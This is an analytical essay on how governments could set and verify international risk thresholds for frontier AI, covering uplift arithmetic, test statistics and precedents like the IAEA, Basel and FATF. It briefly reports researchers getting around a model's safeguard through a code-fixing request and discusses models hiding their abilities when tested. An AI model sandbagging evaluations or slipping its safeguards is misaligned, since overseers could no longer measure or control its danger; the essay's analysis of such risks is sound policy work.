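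Governments then decide how much risk to tolerate. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk that a plant kills a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of operation and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Setting any such figure requires judging how much benefit justifies a given harm, how much safeguards may cost and what to do about uncertainty. Stating the limit in one unit, such as expected deaths, lets governments treat different dangers alike. Without a common unit, a company could apply strict rules to biological weapons and lax ones to cyberattacks without anyone noticing.

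An example with invented numbers shows how to get from a tolerable risk to a capability threshold. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, 0.1% of attempts succeed and each success kills 1,000 people. Then:

expected deaths = attempts × success rate × deaths per success = 20 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 20 a year

If governments will tolerate 20 more deaths a year because of AI, the total may rise to 40. With the same number of attempts, the success rate may therefore rise to 0.2%. The threshold is a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success, which is an uplift of 2. In general:

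uplift threshold = 1 + (extra deaths tolerated ÷ expected deaths without the model)

The threshold changes a good deal with the number of attempts, even when the tolerated risk stays the same:

| Attempts a year | Expected deaths without the model | Success rate that adds 20 deaths | Uplift threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.11% | 1.1 |

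This is a serious problem for an agreement between states, because each government gets its estimate of the number of attempts from its own intelligence services and will not want to explain it. Suppose one government believes there are 20 attempts a year, another believes there are 40, and testers find that a model has an uplift of 1.7. The first would allow the model and the second would not, although both accept the same number of deaths. A government that wants to protect its leading company could also choose a low estimate, and nobody outside that government could prove it wrong.

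Governments could avoid the dispute by limiting the percentage increase in risk instead of the number of extra deaths. If they all accept a doubling of the risk, the threshold is an uplift of 2 whatever the number of attempts, which would be much easier to negotiate. But a doubling would mean 20 extra deaths a year if there are 20 attempts and 200 if there are 200, so they would have agreed on a threshold without agreeing on how much harm it allows. Alternatively, they could adopt one figure for attempts as a convention, as negotiators often do with uncertain quantities, and review it every year.

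The acceptable uplift also depends on how many groups can use the model. If only a quarter of the 20 groups could get the model's help, its uplift could reach 5 before it added 20 deaths. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for a model that anyone can download. It also means a company that restricts access can justify releasing a stronger model, provided its restrictions work.

Governments also have to agree on what to compare a model with. The Berkeley researchers recommend judging "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk against a suitable base case. Under the rising baseline that several companies use, three releases that each doubled the risk would raise expected deaths in the example from 20 to 160.

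The calculation looks more exact than it is. At the starting rate, an attack succeeds about once in 50 years, and the chance of ten years without a success is 82%. At the doubled rate, an attack succeeds about once in 25 years, and that chance is still 67%. It would therefore take decades of experience to show whether the estimates were right. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges people to examine the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe, and the assumptions here need the same scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using such figures to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. The calculation is still worth doing, mainly because governments then have to say which assumption they disagree about.

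### Choosing a test

Testers have to measure something easier that tracks the real danger, because they can't measure an uplift of 2 directly when the starting success rate is 0.1%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would need roughly 23,500 people in each of two groups, and no ethics committee would let them attempt an attack.

Governments could give volunteers a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles one stage of an attack. Suppose 20% finish it with only the internet and 40% finish it with a model's help. About 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. The model doubles the chance of success at this stage, which is an uplift of 2. If it helps at no other stage, the attacker's overall chance of success also doubles, but if it doubles the chance at a second stage too, the overall chance is four times as high. Because the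 same test result can imply different overall risks under different risk models, governments have to agree on the risk model before they can agree on a pass mark.

Network attacks are easier to test because the model can attempt the whole task on computers the testers have set up. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one model had finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, it reported that a later version had finished it in 6 of 10.

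### How sure the testers must be

Suppose governments had agreed to act when a model can finish that attack more than half the time. Ten runs are too few to establish that the first version was below that threshold or that the second was above it.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% exact interval, which covers the true success rates that could reasonably have produced the result. The interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10, so both include 50%. A model that succeeds exactly half the time would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 17% of the time, and six or more about 38% of the time. The two results also don't prove that the later version is better, because if both versions had a true success rate of about 50%, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more runs about 26% of the time.

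More runs narrow the interval, though perhaps less than one would expect. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would be about 21% to 40%, clearly below the 50% threshold. With 60 in 100, it would start at 49.7%, so testers still could not rule out a true rate of 50%. They would need something like 120 successes in 200 runs, for an interval of about 53% to 67%. A long simulated attack can be expensive to run, and testers often have only days with a model before its release.

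Governments therefore have to choose who bears the burden of proof. If testers must prove that a model is over the threshold, the developer can carry on unless the model finishes at least nine of ten runs. If the developer must prove that the model is under the threshold, the developer can carry on only if the model finishes no more than one. Any result from two to eight is inconclusive, so the burden of proof determines whether the developer can carry on. For these two versions, that choice matters more than whether the threshold is 40% or 60%.

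A success rate may also not be the right thing to measure, because an attacker who loses nothing by failing can try again. A model with a true rate of 30% would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval for the first version, the chance would be about 50%. The rate matters more when a defender can detect and block failed attempts. When the victim is unlikely to notice an attack, governments might do better to test whether the model can succeed at least once in a realistic number of tries.

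Governments can use statistics to estimate how much uncertainty remains, but they must decide for themselves how much to accept. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

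### The trigger, the decision and the revision

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes several possible responses when a model crosses a threshold. A developer might have to tell its board or a regulator, pay for deeper tests that include outsiders, or wait for the regulator's permission. Governments could attach different responses to different levels of confidence. In the network example, a model that finished three of ten runs might get another 90 runs before release, while one that finished nine might stay inside the company until somebody had tested its safeguards. This would avoid an all-or-nothing dispute over a few runs. Governments should also set the response before anyone knows the result, because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable.

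In June 2026, the United States restricted access to two AI models without a fixed threshold for doing so. Researchers at Amazon had got around a safeguard on Anthropic's Fable 5 by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site. The Commerce Department then used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Anthropic argued that weaker rival models could do the same thing.

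Around the same time, the White House pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI strategy, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials would keep refusing until they had a standard. But they lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Despite the quick reversal, companies still had no way to know in advance which models the government would object to or what would satisfy it.

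Each country also needs someone with the authority to declare that a model has crossed the shared threshold. Asia Society finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on releases, and that eight Chinese ministries, agencies and armed services have a stake in the subject but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about a model, it would be unclear whose finding counted. Under the simplest rule, a finding by either side would trigger a meeting, and any stronger action would require both to agree.

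Finally, the parts of a threshold need revising at different intervals. The tolerated number of deaths might last for decades, while the estimate of attempts needs a yearly review and a test may become useless within months. Putting everything in a treaty would therefore be a mistake. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its numerical thresholds guesses and notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Another useful model is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without each country having to ratify the change.

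### What the main proposals would do

The five red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included scientists and former politicians, took up the same idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026. In November, two articles in the online journal Just Security argued for restraint by the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) gives the reasons for restraint, and *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* discusses how to achieve it.

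| Proposal | Who sets the line | Who tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues, Beijing statement | Scientists suggest it and national regulators adopt matching rules | Developers must prove they are below it, and an international audit checks each country's rules | Governments can stop a dangerous model, and countries with weaker rules lose access to global markets |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Governments, by agreement | Left to governments | A ban with strong enforcement, which governments would design |
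| Berkeley recommendations | Several groups deliberating together, with regulators able to write the result into law | Developers and others, using benchmarks and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | The developer has to show that the model is safe |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under a mostly independent board | The same body | At first a voluntary review, later no release in the US without a pass |
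| Martin and Kelly | The United States and China, by mutual restraint | Independent auditors | Reports that let others check compliance |

The Beijing statement proposes the strongest consequence for crossing a red line. A country that let its developers cross one could have its models excluded from foreign markets, which would give its government a commercial reason to enforce the rules. But the United States is such a large market that other countries would hurt themselves by excluding its models, and the statement does not explain how to make them do it.

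The Global Call's deadline is less than a month away, and governments have not reached an agreement. Its organisers left the choice of red lines to governments, which made the call easier to sign but left nearly all the difficult negotiation undone.

The Berkeley recommendations are more useful on method. The researchers want wide safety margins because nobody can estimate the risks well, and they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds in the meantime. Such thresholds seem sensible for triggering more tests, but a developer would have stronger grounds to object if an imperfect threshold required it to cancel a model.

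Hassabis's plan is the easiest to put into practice, because the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed it and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. TechCentral reports that AI companies would pay for the body under US government oversight, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The body would test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive or autonomous behaviour, and companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, but at the start of December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed it among ideas that people had suggested.

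The plan gives little detail on how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. That body could keep an untested Chinese model off the official US market, but it could not recall one whose weights were already public. Other governments would also have no say in where the threshold lies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, which would make the decision more accountable to American voters but not to anyone else.

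Martin and Kelly make the boldest claim, that restraint is the rational choice for each of the two powers. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing ahead. A government that expects to gain by racing, whatever the other does, has little reason to keep a promise of restraint. But a speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country that builds a misaligned superintelligence would endanger itself as well as its rival. In that case, each government might prefer to hold back as long as the other does.

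Even then, a government's decision to hold back depends on how much it trusts the other side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values mutual restraint at 4, racing ahead alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and being the only one to hold back at 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if the government is more than two-thirds sure that the other side will keep its word. Audits can help by raising that confidence, but they can't make restraint rational for a government that values racing ahead alone at 5.

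Brookings doubts that the two governments can get this far soon. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that they agree on red lines for cyber operations and biosecurity, but Brookings argues that even this is more than the next phase of their talks can deliver.

Other researchers want treaties with powers of enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold above which AI institutes would audit a model, its security and the developer's management, and could pause development. The existing network of institutes has no such authority, and some of its members can't require developers to let them examine a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and ban some research. Both proposals rely on compute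 because outsiders can check it, although it is a weak measure of danger.

### Nuclear inspectors

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution that the Call for Control might create to the IAEA, according to A News. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency's numerical threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which it treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much material quickly, and it can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

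Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because plutonium is rare, hard to make and possible to weigh. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, since few companies can make them and frontier training needs many of them. But a trained model fits on a few storage drives, and anyone who has it can copy it.

Another weakness of the comparison with the IAEA is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states that agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily. An AI version would have to concentrate on those two countries because they are furthest ahead. The IAEA also depends on states staying in the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

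Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that civil aviation is a better precedent than nuclear technology, which began in secret, whereas people already use AI every day. The UN's aviation agency sets minimum standards, and a country can refuse to recognise an aircraft's certificate if it was issued under lower ones. This approach suits products that cross borders, but it would do less about an AI model that causes damage before its developer has offered it to anyone, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer.

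### Bank capital rules

The Basel Committee of banking supervisors has no power over any bank. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in ordinary company loans, and $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which counted half as much. Governments put the rule into their own laws, and many countries outside the committee copied it.

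Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former head of the US communications regulator, attributes the success of such bodies to real penalties, according to TechCentral. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said. Much of the pressure behind Basel came from market access. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a capital standard, and other countries had to consider whether their banks could still do business in New York and London if they didn't follow it. This is encouraging for a small group of governments that wants to set an AI threshold without waiting for everyone. But other banks needed access to New York and London, and a coalition without the United States or China has no comparable leverage over AI developers.

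AI also lacks a common unit like the capital ratio, and it lacks the long record of losses that supervisors used to judge whether that ratio was adequate. Banks found ways around the rules even though supervisors had both. When the committee let large banks estimate some risks with their own models, some produced suspiciously low estimates. The committee's final rules limit how much those models can reduce a bank's total, so that its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. AI companies have the same incentive to produce low risk estimates. Governments could let them use their own tests but treat a model as over the threshold whenever it fails a common test, even if it passed the company's own.

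### Peer review against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, sends experts from member countries to review another country's laws against money laundering and whether those laws work in practice. The FATF then publishes the findings and lists countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks examine payments from a listed country more closely, so doing business there becomes slower and more expensive. Many governments change their laws to get off the list.

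This approach requires less of states than the other two because the reviewers judge the government and don't need to inspect every bank. For AI, reviewers from Japan and Kenya might ask whether American testers see models before release, whether they ran enough tests and whether anyone could stop a launch. They could answer these questions without access to model weights. The United States and China both belong to the FATF, so neither objects to peer review in principle.

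But AI has no obvious counterpart to the banks. Chip sellers, cloud companies and public buyers could treat a country's developers with more suspicion after a bad review, though most have no legal duty to. American power over the dollar also helps make the FATF's lists effective, and the United States would be one of the first countries an AI review examined. Peer review is probably the easiest of the three to copy, but its penalties would at first be the weakest.

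All three systems became stricter after something went wrong. Bank supervisors formed the Basel Committee after a German bank collapsed in 1974, and they tightened capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis. The IAEA gained wider inspection powers after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on AI may also be possible only in a crisis. If so, governments have good reason to work out thresholds now, because thresholds drafted in the week after a disaster are unlikely to be well thought out.

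### Objections to thresholds

The most common objection to thresholds is that they go out of date. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that thresholds tied to particular properties of models can become outdated quickly and are hard to update, and proposes regulating large developers as companies instead. That would settle whom to regulate, since a firm that spends billions on frontier research is easy to identify. But the firm and its regulator would still need a threshold to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, so the two approaches work better together. A tolerated level of risk goes out of date much more slowly than a compute figure, because it doesn't depend on how developers build their models.

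Review dates alone may not be enough, particularly if AI speeds up AI research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the American advocacy group ARI, would require developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and to report major changes within four business days. Governments could use such reports to bring a review forward. However, the plan covers only reports to the US government, so other states would not see them unless Washington shared them.

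A harder objection is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A high score is good evidence of a dangerous ability, since a model can hardly carry out an attack by accident, but a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the model may have held back or the tester may have tested it poorly. Governments can allow for this with the safety margins that the Berkeley researchers recommend. If testers believed that a model might hide up to 40% of its successes, governments with a real threshold of 50% would need to act at a measured success rate of 30%, the rate that the first model in the UK tests scored.

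Nobody knows how to choose that 40%, and no margin helps if a model hides its ability completely. Testers can search transcripts, as the AI institutes advise, train the model further on the task to see whether a hidden ability appears, and compare its scores with its behaviour in ordinary use. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. The objection is still a poor argument against a threshold, because a government without one would have to rely on the same tests and would have no agreed response to the results.

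Checking whether states respect a threshold can require less disclosure than people assume, though some doubt that states will ever reveal enough. A UN brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), describes verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes tracking chips, confirming that they aren't running large training jobs, and certifying evaluations. Inspectors could count chips in data centres, much as American and Russian inspectors counted missiles under the START treaties.

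Counting chips can help verify a compute threshold, but verifying a capability threshold requires access to the model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describes one way to limit that access. Two states would build a data centre that both had checked, and computers there would run calculations without exposing the underlying data. China, for example, could submit an encrypted model and the United States an agreed set of hacking tasks. The test would show both states whether the model had crossed the threshold without revealing its weights. They would still need to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer was using elsewhere. According to the report, checks on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder.

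The 1963 test ban suggests that before then, governments might start by agreeing on what they can easily check, such as very large training runs, and leave out whatever needs intrusive inspection. That would be progress, but it would miss a small model that had learned dangerous skills from a larger one.

The last objection is that developers can treat any risk below a threshold as acceptable. If governments must act when a model completes an attack in 50% of runs, a developer may stop improving its safeguards at 49%. Between its two limits, Britain's nuclear regulator requires further safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate. Experts favoured the same rule in the OECD's survey. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that critics find this rule vague and fear that it holds back innovation, but it removes the incentive to stop just under the upper limit.

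A lower threshold that triggered mild duties would have a similar effect. Biometric Update describes a November 2026 paper in which Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University rejects licensing. He proposes instead that developers confidentially notify a regulator about models with serious cyber capabilities, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access. A developer at 49% would already have duties, and crossing 50% would add to them. This works only while the developer controls who uses the model, so the lower threshold would have to apply before a developer openly releases a model's weights.
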